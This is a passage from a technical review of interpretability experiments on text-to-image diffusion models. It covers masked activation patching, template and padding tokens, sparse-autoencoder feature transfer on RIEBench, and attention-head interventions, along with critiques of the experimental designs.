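The table gives the average DINO-I similarity of the patched images to the source and target images, and the joint score, which is the product of the two similarities divided by 100.

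| Model (denoising steps) | No mask: source | No mask: target | No mask: joint | Mask: source | Mask: target | Mask: joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell (1) | 96.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 42.4 | 47.5 | 20.1 |
| FLUX.1-dev (28) | 99.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 61.4 | 31.3 | 19.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein (4) | 98.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 58.0 | 32.9 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-Image (28) | 96.0 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 48.6 | 37.1 | 18.0 |
| SANA 1.5 (20) | 96.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 | 65.0 | 26.1 | 17.0 |

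Patching without a mask nearly copied the source image in all five models. FLUX.1-schnell is the most informative case because it ran for a single step, so no earlier denoising could have built up the source image in the latent. The patch did not overwrite its text tokens, which started from the target prompt, but the copied image activations still overrode that prompt. In the other models, each patched step also passes a more source-like latent to the next, which makes a near-copy less surprising.

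*Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* lists 3,072 channels for FLUX.1, so the 1,024 copied channels are a third of the model's width. The 12 channels that outline the subject are 0.4% of it. The transfer results involve many more channels than that, so they do not support a claim about a handful of channels.

Similarity to the source fell sharply with the mask. Part of this drop is unavoidable because DINO-I compares whole images and the background now comes from the target. The score doesn't measure how often the source's subject appeared intact in the masked region.

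The joint score can also be high even if no single image combines both pictures, since the published figures match the product of the two averages over all pairs. On FLUX.1-schnell, the unpatched source and target images have a similarity of about 3. Returning the unpatched source for half the pairs and the unpatched target for the rest would average about 51 on each measure, for a joint score of about 26, which is higher than the patch's 20.1. The rise from 3.0 to 20.1 confirms that the mask preserved much of the target, but it is weak evidence that the patch transferred whole objects. The example images are better evidence, since they show coherent combinations of the two pictures.

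On FLUX.1-dev, a simple baseline scored slightly higher than the masked patch. Mixing the latents of the two runs once, at the first step, gave a joint score of 20.4, though mixing them at every step did poorly. On the other four models, the masked patch beat every version of latent mixing.

### Whether the strong channels are special

Turri and colleagues also kept the subject mask and varied which channels they copied. The table shows the similarity to the source after copying 1,024 channels from the top of the ranking, from the bottom, or at random.

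| Model | Strongest channels | Random channels | Weakest channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 42.4 | 22.6 | 34.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 61.4 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 58.0 | 50.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 48.6 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| SANA 1.5 | 71.3 | 65.1 | 61.8 |

In Qwen-Image, only the strongest channels transferred much of the source. In FLUX.2-klein and SANA 1.5, the choice of channels made little difference, with almost equal joint scores for the strongest and weakest. FLUX.1 lies in between. The strongest and weakest thirds of its channels do not overlap, yet each moved the image a long way towards the source. Information about the subject therefore seems to be spread redundantly over many FLUX channels.

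The ranking method may help explain this. A channel that is strongly positive on the cat and strongly negative on the sofa can average close to zero, so it would rank among the weakest even though it separates the two well.

The choice of mask mattered more on FLUX.1-schnell than on FLUX.2-klein. With the strongest channels, replacing the subject mask with masks chosen by two other criteria, one of them random, lowered the joint score from 20.1 to about 16 on FLUX.1-schnell, but only from 19.1 to between 18 and 19 on FLUX.2-klein. These scores do not correct for mask area, so part of the difference could come from how many positions each patch overwrote.

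Turri and colleagues acknowledge that their masks separate the subject from the background but don't distinguish the objects or parts within the subject. If the subject is a woman holding a cat, the patch copies both.

### Fine detail or identity

*Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* reaches the seemingly opposite conclusion that the largest channels mainly supported fine detail and had little influence on what the picture showed. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Diffusion Transformers*, repeat this conclusion and extend the work to more models.

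The main experiment set the largest channels to zero after one block, one of 1,536 channels in Stable Diffusion 3 and two of 3,072 in FLUX.1. The images lost texture and small parts such as eyes and hair, but kept their objects, colours and layout. In paired comparisons, the damaged images scored higher than the originals on two automatic measures of prompt match 46% and 51% of the time, close to chance, but on two measures of image quality only 3% and 8% of the time. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other channels had almost no visible effect.

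The two results can both be true because one experiment changed far more of the model than the other. Turri and colleagues copied 512 times as many FLUX.1 channels, in 19 blocks instead of one. Most of those channels are not massive by Gan and colleagues' definition, which requires a magnitude above a set multiple of the median. When Turri and colleagues varied the number of channels they copied, copying a small number left the image close to the target.

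Zeroing a channel and copying it between runs also test different things. The typical size of the largest channels barely changed across 1,000 prompts. If a channel has nearly the same values in the source and target runs, copying it changes almost nothing, while zeroing it removes a large signal that later blocks normally receive. A channel can therefore be essential for clean texture without carrying any information about whether the object is a cat.

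A channel with a constant average can still have a useful spatial pattern. For example, if a channel has the value 200 on the half of the tokens where the subject is and 100 on the rest, its average is 150 whichever half the subject occupies. Gan and colleagues found structured maps in these channels, which fits the finding that 12 of them can roughly outline the subject, although an outline shows the subject's location without identifying it.

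One of their own results makes a strict division between detail and meaning harder to defend. Their method, Detail Guidance, runs the model a second time with the largest channels suppressed and pushes the prediction away from that weaker version:

guided prediction = prediction + w × (prediction − prediction with channels suppressed)

Without classifier-free guidance, this raised BLIPScore, a measure of prompt match, from 70.09 to 83.66 on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Such a large gain suggests that the channels affect more than detail, but a cleaner image may also be easier for the scoring model to recognise.

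A local version of Detail Guidance suppresses the channels only at chosen positions, but it is not a good test of object identity. The suppressed pass keeps more than 99% of each channel's value at the first step and less than 1% only at the end of the run. By then, the object's identity is probably already fixed.

Turri and colleagues' claim that strong channels are the main carriers of meaning remains in dispute. Their channel comparison supports it for Qwen-Image but not for FLUX.2-klein or SANA 1.5. A cleaner test would copy only the few channels above Gan and colleagues' threshold and, separately, only the rest of the 1,024, using the same mask and layers. If the rest transferred the subject just as well, the strong channels would not be its main carriers.

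### Template tokens in Qwen-Image

A model may also keep an object's identity outside the image positions. In Qwen-Image, an apple disappeared when Li and colleagues stopped the five template tokens from attending to the image positions in the first two blocks.

Blocking this attention in the first block alone had little effect. The image positions contain only noise when they enter that block, so Li and colleagues infer that the prompt's meaning reaches the image positions there and the template tokens in the second block. Later blocks can then use the template tokens instead of the words. Across 553 short prompts, 76% of the attention from image positions to text went to the five template tokens.

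One experiment tested which attention heads mattered for object identity by generating images of an apple and a banana, then copying the banana run's queries, keys and values into the apple run for a growing number of the model's 1,440 heads (24 in each of 60 blocks). When the copying started with the heads that attend most to the prompt's words, the apple did not become a banana, and the image drifted towards the portrait of a person that the model produces from an empty prompt. When it started with the heads that attend least to the words, the apple became a banana once about 18% of the heads had been copied.

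The heads that attend most to the word "apple" are therefore not the ones that determine which fruit appears. Each swap copied activations at every text and image token, so the swaps identify the heads that matter but don't show which tokens hold the fruit's identity.

The roughly 270 most effective heads were concentrated at the two ends of the network, with 89 in the first ten blocks, 85 in the last ten and 96 in the forty between. Swapping only the early group changed the fruit cleanly, swapping only the middle group barely changed it, and swapping only the late group changed it with visible distortion.

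The head swap result can be reconciled with the masked patching study, where a patch in Qwen-Image's middle third nearly reproduced the source when it covered all image positions. That study overwrote channels of the residual stream, while the head swap changed only what a few heads add to it. Early blocks can therefore determine which fruit appears, and the residual stream can carry that information through the middle of the network.

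### Whether the template tokens are a store

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues copied the queries, keys and values of either the template tokens or the prompt's words from the banana run into the apple run, over an increasing number of blocks. Swapping the template tokens disrupted the apple after only a fraction of the blocks, while swapping the words left it almost intact until nearly all the blocks had been swapped. Neither swap produced a banana. With the image tokens left untouched, even a full swap only pushed the picture towards the default portrait.

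The template tokens were thus not sufficient in this test, although the blocking experiment suggests that they were necessary for the apple. Li and colleagues conclude that the words, and particularly the image tokens, also hold part of the object's meaning. The template tokens seem to help maintain an identity that the image positions also carry. Some of the damage from blocking may be indirect, because image positions give the template tokens about 19% of their attention and would receive unusual values from them.

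The evidence from later denoising steps is even weaker. Li and colleagues removed 288 heads during the last 80% of the run and scored the results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain the requested objects with the right counts, colours and positions.

| Heads removed | GenEval score |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1 |
| Those attending most to the prompt's words | 75.5 |
| Those attending most to the template tokens | 69.6 |
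| Random heads | 51.3 |

Heads that attend to the template tokens mattered more than heads that attend to the words, but much less than randomly chosen heads. After the first fifth of the run, the picture did not depend especially strongly on them. This result is consistent with the partly formed image already carrying the object by then.

Li and colleagues ran the head and token swaps on a version of Qwen-Image made for two-step generation, but used only one step. They obtained similar head-swap results on FLUX.2 and Krea-2-Turbo, whose prompts also contain template tokens. In FLUX.2, 33 template tokens received 92% of the attention from image positions to text.

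In models without a chat template, the most-attended tokens seem less important. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, removed three such tokens from FLUX.1 throughout denoising: an early text token, the last text token, and the image token in the bottom-left corner. The GenEval score fell from 67.14 to 64.81, while the score on DPG-Bench, which has longer prompts, rose from 83.67 to 84.19. Wu and Summa likewise found that images from Stable Diffusion 3 still matched the prompt when they blocked the model's most-attended tokens. High attention to a token is therefore not enough evidence that it stores meaning.

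In the FLUX.1 study, between 41% and 50% of the model's most-attended tokens were image tokens, depending on the stage of the run, whereas almost all of them were text tokens in Stable Diffusion 3. A control mask in the bottom-left corner of a FLUX.1 image could cover one of these highly attended image tokens.

### A particular person and a kind of object

A single word can distinguish an apple from a banana, but not one particular face from another. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* tested what information text tokens carry when FLUX.2-klein works from both an instruction and a reference image. The instructions never named the property under study. For example, "draw a chair in this color" came with a plain red reference image, so the red had to come from the reference.

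The patching experiment paired two edits with the same instruction but different reference images and different noise. At every step, it copied the text-token activations from one edit into the other. It did this after the eighth double-stream block for style and people, and used the tenth single-stream block for colour. Single-stream blocks come later in the model and process all tokens with shared weights. The other main experiment blocked attention to the reference image in every layer, either from the text tokens or from the tokens of the image being generated. A vision-language model judged the results.

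| Intervention | Colour | Style | A person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy all text tokens: property transferred | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |
| Copy only padding tokens: property transferred | 85.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| Copy only instruction tokens: property transferred | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Block text from the reference: property lost | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Block generated image from the reference: property lost | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |

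Padding tokens only fill the instruction up to a fixed length, but they carried nearly all the colour and style that the text tokens transferred. A person's identity hardly ever transferred through the text tokens, and blocking the direct route between the two images destroyed it most often.

The direct route may not fully explain identity. Blocking the text tokens from the reference also destroyed a person's identity in 45.6% of the edits (plus or minus about ten percentage points). The text tokens may contribute general traits that help preserve a likeness, or the block may disturb the computation in other ways. Images decoded from the text tokens alone sometimes matched a person's apparent ethnicity, but none reproduced the individual.

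A stricter test confirmed, in selected examples, that colour and style can reach the generated image through the text tokens. The test prevented the generated image from attending to the reference in every block, and removed the text tokens' access to the reference after a chosen block. The image still took on the reference's style if the text tokens had access through the eighth double-stream block, and its colour if they had access through the tenth single-stream block. By those points, the text tokens held enough information to pass on the property without further access to the reference.

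These results need not conflict with the Qwen-Image study. Template tokens can help maintain "apple" because the kind of object is simple enough for text-like activations to represent, while the exact appearance of a face may need many image positions. The tasks also differed, since ordinary text-to-image generation has no reference image to take a face from.

Turri and colleagues provide related evidence from personalisation, an editing task that puts a particular subject from a photograph into a new scene. They compared their masked patch with TokenVerse, which passes the subject's features through the text tokens. On FLUX.1-dev, similarity to the reconstructed subject was 85.9 with the patch and 67.0 with TokenVerse, but the patch also lowered the match with the new prompt from 82.5 to 75.3. Human raters preferred the patch for faithfulness in 92% of comparisons on FLUX.1-dev, but in only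 57% on SANA 1.5. These results suggest that image positions carry an individual's appearance better than text tokens do.

### What a mask over image positions can miss

A regional patch initially leaves the text tokens with their values from the target run, so Qwen-Image's template tokens may help restore the old object. In a FLUX.2-klein edit, the padding tokens may restore the old colour or style in the same way.

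A successful patch can also hide the role of the text tokens. Turri and colleagues produced a near-copy of the source by patching all of Qwen-Image's image positions in 20 blocks at each of 28 steps. The text tokens could repeatedly have received information about the source object from the patched positions and passed it on, so they may have contributed to the result.

An experimenter can separate the effects of the object's positions and the text tokens by patching each alone and then both together, at the same block and step. The prompts should differ only in the object's name, because patching the text tokens would otherwise change the background too. If the new object appears only when both are patched, neither set of activations was sufficient alone. Patching the words, template tokens and padding tokens separately would then show which of them has to accompany the patch at the object's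 positions.

In a further check, the experimenter masks one dog in a picture of two, copies activations from a cat into its positions, and leaves the text tokens free to change. If the other dog also turns into a cat, the text tokens may have carried the new identity to it. Repeating the patch with the text tokens held at their original values would show whether direct attention between image positions is enough to change the second dog.

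## Locating attributes and parts: colour, material, style and small details

An experimenter can mask an object by following its outline, but attributes and parts are harder to mask. A toaster's colour occupies the same positions as the toaster, but a watercolour style covers the whole image, and a unicorn's horn fills only a few positions.

The grid limits how precisely a mask can isolate a small part, as it does for a thin pole. On the 16 by 16 feature map of a 512 by 512 image, each position covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a horn 32 pixels wide and 96 high fills three positions if it lines up with the grid. If it straddles two columns, half of the patched area is forehead or sky.

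Style covers the whole image, and a mask of that size leaves no room for a control mask elsewhere. The experimenter can instead patch only the left half, for example with activations from a watercolour. If only that half turns into a watercolour, the style depends on the activations at each position. If the whole picture changes, later layers have spread the style from the patched half.

Colour can also spread beyond its object. In an example from *ColorEdit* (2024), a method for recolouring objects, editing models had to turn a toaster white, grey or green. When the cross-attention for the colour word reached the background, the background changed colour too.

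The layers that matter for an attribute may also depend on whether the prompt mentions it. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues generated images from open prompts such as "a photo of flowers" and used a classifier to label attributes the prompts left unspecified. They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the model's activations, and the probes were more accurate after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers. Shifting the activations of two to four self-attention layers along a probe's direction also reduced Stable Diffusion v1.5's gender imbalance from 0.564 to 0.087, where 0 means that the images match the desired proportions. The colour red could therefore depend on different layers when the prompt names it than when it doesn't. The probes used activations averaged over all positions, so they do not show where in the image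 an attribute is represented.

### How RIEBench transfers an attribute

RIEBench tests regional transfers of attributes as well as objects. Surkov, Wendler and colleagues introduced it in *One-Step is Enough* (2024, revised 2025). They worked with four transformer blocks of SDXL Turbo, all with 16 by 16 feature maps: down.2.1 just before the bottleneck, mid.0 in the bottleneck, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 at the start of the up-sampling path.

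For each block, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 5,120 features on the updates from 1.5 million one-step generations. It approximates the 1,280 numbers in the update at position p as

update(p) ≈ Σ Sᵢ(p) × fᵢ

where fᵢ is the fixed vector of feature i and Sᵢ(p) is its strength at that position.

RIEBench takes its prompts from PIEBench, an image editing benchmark. The source and target runs start from the same noise, and their prompts differ in one visual aspect. The benchmark covers nine kinds of edit: changing, adding or deleting an object, and changing its content, pose, colour, material, background or style. Surkov and colleagues started with the first 50 examples of each kind, so each has at most 50 pairs. They checked by hand that the relevant details were visible and that the SAM 2 masks selected only those details.

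To choose which features to transfer, they averaged each feature's strength over the mask and the denoising steps, then computed

score of feature i = (mean strength in source mask / sum for all features) − (mean strength in target mask / sum for all features)

One published pair has the source prompt "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the target prompt "a cute little bunny with big eyes", so the edit makes the bunny look more like a pig. This table uses invented feature names and strengths to show how the ranking works.

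| Feature | Mean in pig mask (sum 60) | Mean in bunny mask (sum 50) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink skin | 6 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Snout | 3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Big eyes | 6 | 5 | 0.00 |
| Long ears | 0 | 4 | −0.08 |

The edit would add the pink skin and the snout, subtract the long ears and leave the eyes alone. With λ as the strength of the edit, the new update is

new update = target update + λ × (M_source × Σ Sᵢ^source fᵢ − M_target × Σ Sⱼ^target fⱼ)

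where i runs over the features with the highest scores and j over those with the lowest. The added features keep the positions they had in the pig image. In another pair, with a leopard and a bird on a rock, the result combined visual features of both animals.

Averaging over the mask lowers the scores of features for small parts. If the snout fills 4 of the pig's 80 positions, a snout feature with a strength of 60 at those positions has a mean of only 3, while a skin feature with a strength of 6 at every position has a mean of 6. The ranking may therefore leave out a horn or a snout that an observer would easily notice.

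Adding and deleting objects require different comparisons. To add an object, Surkov and colleagues measured both runs inside the source mask, because the target has no object to outline. To delete one, they compared the object with its surroundings in the same image, then subtracted the object's strongest features and added those of the background. In a common failure, the object reappeared elsewhere in the picture. Removing features from one region therefore doesn't remove the model's tendency to draw the object, which is still in the prompt.

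### Features, neurons and raw activations

Surkov and colleagues compared transferring autoencoder features, individual neurons inside the transformer blocks, and the raw updates. They transferred 40 to 640 features or 12,800 to 204,800 neurons. For each edit, they measured the LPIPS distance from the original image and the gain in CLIP similarity to the edit prompt. A better method achieves a larger gain for the same distance.

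An earlier version of the paper reported that features did better than neurons in eight of the nine categories, all but deletion. The October 2025 revision reports only that features match neurons while needing far fewer units. At each of the five sizes tested, the neuron transfer used 320 times as many units as the feature transfer. The main advantage of features is therefore that they are more selective, which matters when the aim is to find out what carries a colour.

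Transferring more features brings the result closer to that of a raw transfer, because all the features together reconstruct the whole update except for the autoencoder's error. When a raw transfer changes the colour, any of the thousands of features in the region could therefore have caused the change.

All three methods used the same masks, so the comparison doesn't test whether the choice of region matters. CLIP scores the whole picture, so an edit that recoloured the sofa as well as the cat could get a high score, although the LPIPS distance would rise.

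### Which block serves which edit

Surkov and colleagues removed each block's update one at a time, and the pictures changed in different ways depending on the block. They also took images in which a feature was strongly active and raised or lowered the feature's strength in proportion to its original activation. The table gives the average colour change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 765, when they added five times the original activation. "Inside" means where the feature was strongly active, and "outside" means where it was inactive. The published table's caption lists these two in the opposite order, but the accompanying text supports the order used here.

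| Block | What changed when its update was removed | Change inside | Change outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition, including object size, orientation and framing | 101.4 | 78.7 |
| mid.0 | Subtle changes that were hard to describe | 33.2 | 15.2 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 63.6 | 23.3 |
| up.0.1 | Most colours and textures | 68.6 | 21.9 |

For down.2.1, the change outside the edited area was 78% as large as the change inside it, compared with 32% for up.0.1. A local edit at up.0.1 is therefore much better suited to recolouring one object. In one example, Surkov and colleagues changed several textures in the same picture one after another and left the rest almost unchanged.

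Further tests support the link between up.0.1 and texture. Images generated from an empty prompt, with a single up.0.1 feature switched on across the whole image, had a CLIP similarity of 0.20 to the word "texture", compared with 0.18 for real photographs of textures, 0.16 for images from down.2.1 features and 0.13 for random images. The regions that activated an up.0.1 feature were also more uniform in colour than the regions that activated features in other blocks, though the difference was modest compared with the variation between features.

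The up.0.0 features often corresponded to small parts, such as the buttons on a suit, a collar or an animal's lower jaw. They had a clear effect only in a suitable context. With an empty prompt, they produced abstract images that were hard to relate to those parts.

RIEBench also counts how often the ranking selected features from each block. For changes of colour, material, background and style, most came from up.0.1, while up.0.0 contributed most for the other five categories. The ranking selected few features from mid.0 or down.2.1, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because down.2.1 features had strong effects when they added them by hand.

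The number of features in a block that differ between the paired runs is weak evidence of what the block causes. The two runs share their noise and most of their prompt, so their composition is usually similar. A block that sets the composition will therefore supply few differing features, even if it strongly affects the image.

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, edited the blocks separately, using the same autoencoders and 20 concepts such as dogs, towers and the sea. He inserted a concept by adding its features inside the SAM 3 mask of a different object, and removed one by suppressing its features at every position. The table gives the results for his own method of choosing features, with edit strengths from a search over generated images.

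| Block | Removal score | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.911 | 2.641 |
| mid.0 | 0.714 | 0.782 |
| up.0.0 | 0.846 | 1.264 |
| up.0.1 | 0.756 | 1.400 |

The removal score averages the share of images that lose the concept and the share of other images that keep their own concept, so an edit with no effect scores about 0.5. The insertion score divides the change in a classifier's output for the inserted concept by the average change for the other 19 concepts. It uses absolute changes, so it would also rise if the edit made the concept less recognisable.

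In this direct test, down.2.1 was the best block for both inserting and removing objects, although RIEBench rarely selected its features. This is probably because Baker inserted concepts into unrelated pictures, while RIEBench compared pictures with nearly the same layout. The conference slides for *One-Step is Enough* also list adding objects as a role of down.2.1, along with changing style. They list details under up.0.0, and colour and texture under up.0.1.

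Baker calls his block comparison preliminary. He used a single denoising step and one seed, and tested no colours or materials. His results therefore do not weaken the evidence for up.0.1, but they make it doubtful that up.0.0 is generally the best place to add an object.

### From one step to many, and to FLUX

*One-Step is Enough* tested whether features that autoencoders learned from images generated in one step also work in longer runs. Without further training, the autoencoders reconstructed the updates well throughout four-step SDXL Turbo and the multi-step SDXL base model. After the first few steps, the active features changed little from one step to the next.

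Good reconstruction shows that the same features can describe the later activations. The evidence that they also have the same effect comes from examples, such as a down.2.1 feature that made pictures look more "evil" in one-step and four-step SDXL Turbo and in the 25-step base model. With guidance, opposite edits in the prompted and unprompted passes worked best.

For FLUX.1-schnell, Surkov and colleagues trained a new autoencoder with 12,288 features on layer 18's update to the image tokens. They chose this layer because its activations were unusually large and because patching or removing it had a strong effect in exploratory experiments. The features also produced recognisable changes in four-step FLUX.1-schnell and 25-step FLUX.1-dev.

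However, they added each feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards. The examples therefore show that a direction learned at layer 18 can control an attribute, but not that layer 18 alone holds or creates it. Adding the feature at one layer at a time would test this. There is also no FLUX equivalent of the RIEBench block comparison, so the division of roles between blocks in SDXL Turbo may not hold for transformers.

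### Horns, wings and single attention heads

A block's update combines the outputs of many attention heads. Patch Explorer, an interactive tool that Grabe and colleagues presented at a 2025 workshop, lets users intervene on each head separately. It displays each cross-attention head's output as a grid of patches. The user selects heads, positions and a range of denoising steps, then chooses one of two interventions.

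Scaling multiplies the head's output at the selected positions by a number, so 0 removes its contribution and a number above 1 strengthens it. Encoding replaces the output with the one the head gives for another prompt. This is closer to activation patching than scaling is, but the new information comes from a different text rather than a second finished image.

Removing heads 3 and 4 in layer 9 erased a unicorn's horn. When Grabe and colleagues scaled these heads up instead, horns became more pronounced on unicorns and other horned animals, which suggests that the heads help draw horns in general. Scaling down head 7 in layer 8 removed a Pegasus's wings, leaving an ordinary horse.

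Grabe and colleagues also wrote the output for "unicorn" into the relevant heads over a growing range of steps, and a horn gradually appeared on a horse. For the Pegasus, they gradually increased the head's contribution and followed how the wings formed.

Patching a growing range of steps changes both the timing and the total amount of intervention. If the horn appears only after ten patched steps, the tenth step may be decisive, or the horn may need the accumulated change from all ten. Patching a fixed number of consecutive steps at different points in the run would distinguish these explanations.

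These cases are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the same attention heads control a horn or how many others could do the same. Two control patches would make the horn example more informative. Patching "unicorn" into other attention heads at the forehead would test whether the effect is specific to heads 3 and 4. The second control would patch heads 3 and 4 at the horse's flank, to test whether they can produce a horn anywhere or only on the horse's head.

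### What each kind of patch can separate

Patches of whole activations, single heads and single features can all use the same spatial mask, but they change different amounts of the information at each position.

| Patch | What it changes at each masked position | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | Every channel of the chosen tensor | Regions, layers and steps | Colour, shape and identity at the same position |
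| Single head | One head's contribution | That head's contribution from those of other heads | Different attributes that the same head supplies |
| Single feature | A multiple of one learned direction | One attribute from others in the same region | Attributes that the autoencoder has combined or failed to learn |

Full activations can also carry information about their original location. Surkov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a position's row and column from the inputs to the four SDXL Turbo blocks. The probes were between 95.6% and 99.4% accurate, although the U-Net adds no explicit position signal. Patching full activations from one side of the image to the other to move a colour could therefore change more than the colour.

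Single features are more selective, but if patching one fails, that is only weak evidence that the region lacks the attribute. Surkov and colleagues used a vision-language model to caption the down.2.1 features, then found the 100 prompts closest to each caption. On average, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of the resulting images, compared with 6% for a random baseline. The other images may have contained the attribute in a form that the feature missed, or the caption may have been wrong.

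Results also vary between concepts. Baker removed bears almost perfectly using the features he selected at down.2.1, scoring 1.000, but scored only 0.510 for humans. Information about humans could be spread over more features than he selected, or other blocks and the prompt could have restored the humans.

A practical approach is to start with a full patch, which is the most likely to show that a region matters, and then narrow it to heads or features while keeping the mask, layer and steps fixed. If the full patch transfers a glass texture but no single feature does, the experimenter should test several features together before concluding that the autoencoder fails to capture the texture.

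### When an attribute patch changes the shape

Even a feature that represents only colour can transfer an outline. Suppose the source shows a red apple and the target a green pear. The feature for red is active only where the apple is, so copying its strengths position by position adds a red, apple-shaped area to the pear image. RIEBench also keeps the source positions for its colour, material and style edits. This causes little trouble when the two objects have nearly the same outline, but otherwise the colour feature can appear to carry shape as well.

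The experimenter can avoid copying the outline by averaging the feature's strength over the source object and adding that average evenly inside the target's mask:

new update(p) = update(p) + λ × mean strength × M_target(p) × f

This patch contains no outline except the pear's own, so if the pear still becomes rounder, the change must come from the feature vector or from how later layers respond to it. Baker's insertions have the same form, but he takes the average strengths from the autoencoder's training data.

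The choice of block and step also affects what a patch changes. Features from down.2.1 can alter the composition while adding a texture, and early style edits in Stable Diffusion v1.4 changed the layout more than the style. A colour patch should therefore begin at a later block or step, where it is less likely to change the shape. If it fails there, the experimenter can move it earlier and note when the outline starts to change.

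Some attributes are also hard to separate from shape because they usually occur with particular shapes. Images with tiger stripes mostly show tigers, so a learned stripe feature might include part of a tiger's face. Adding the feature to a teapot is a stricter test than adding it to a cat, because feline ears on a teapot would clearly show that the feature encodes more than stripes.

The pair of runs determines whether the experiment can detect such a side effect. A red ball and a blue ball can show whether a patch transfers colour, but not whether it also copies shape, because both objects are balls. Using a red cube as the source and a blue ball as the target allows separate recovery scores for colour and shape. If the full patch scores 0.9 on both and a feature patch scores 0.8 on colour and 0.1 on shape, the feature patch transfers most of the colour but little of the shape. Repeating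 the test with a red ball and a blue cube would check whether the result depends on balls being easier to recolour than to reshape.
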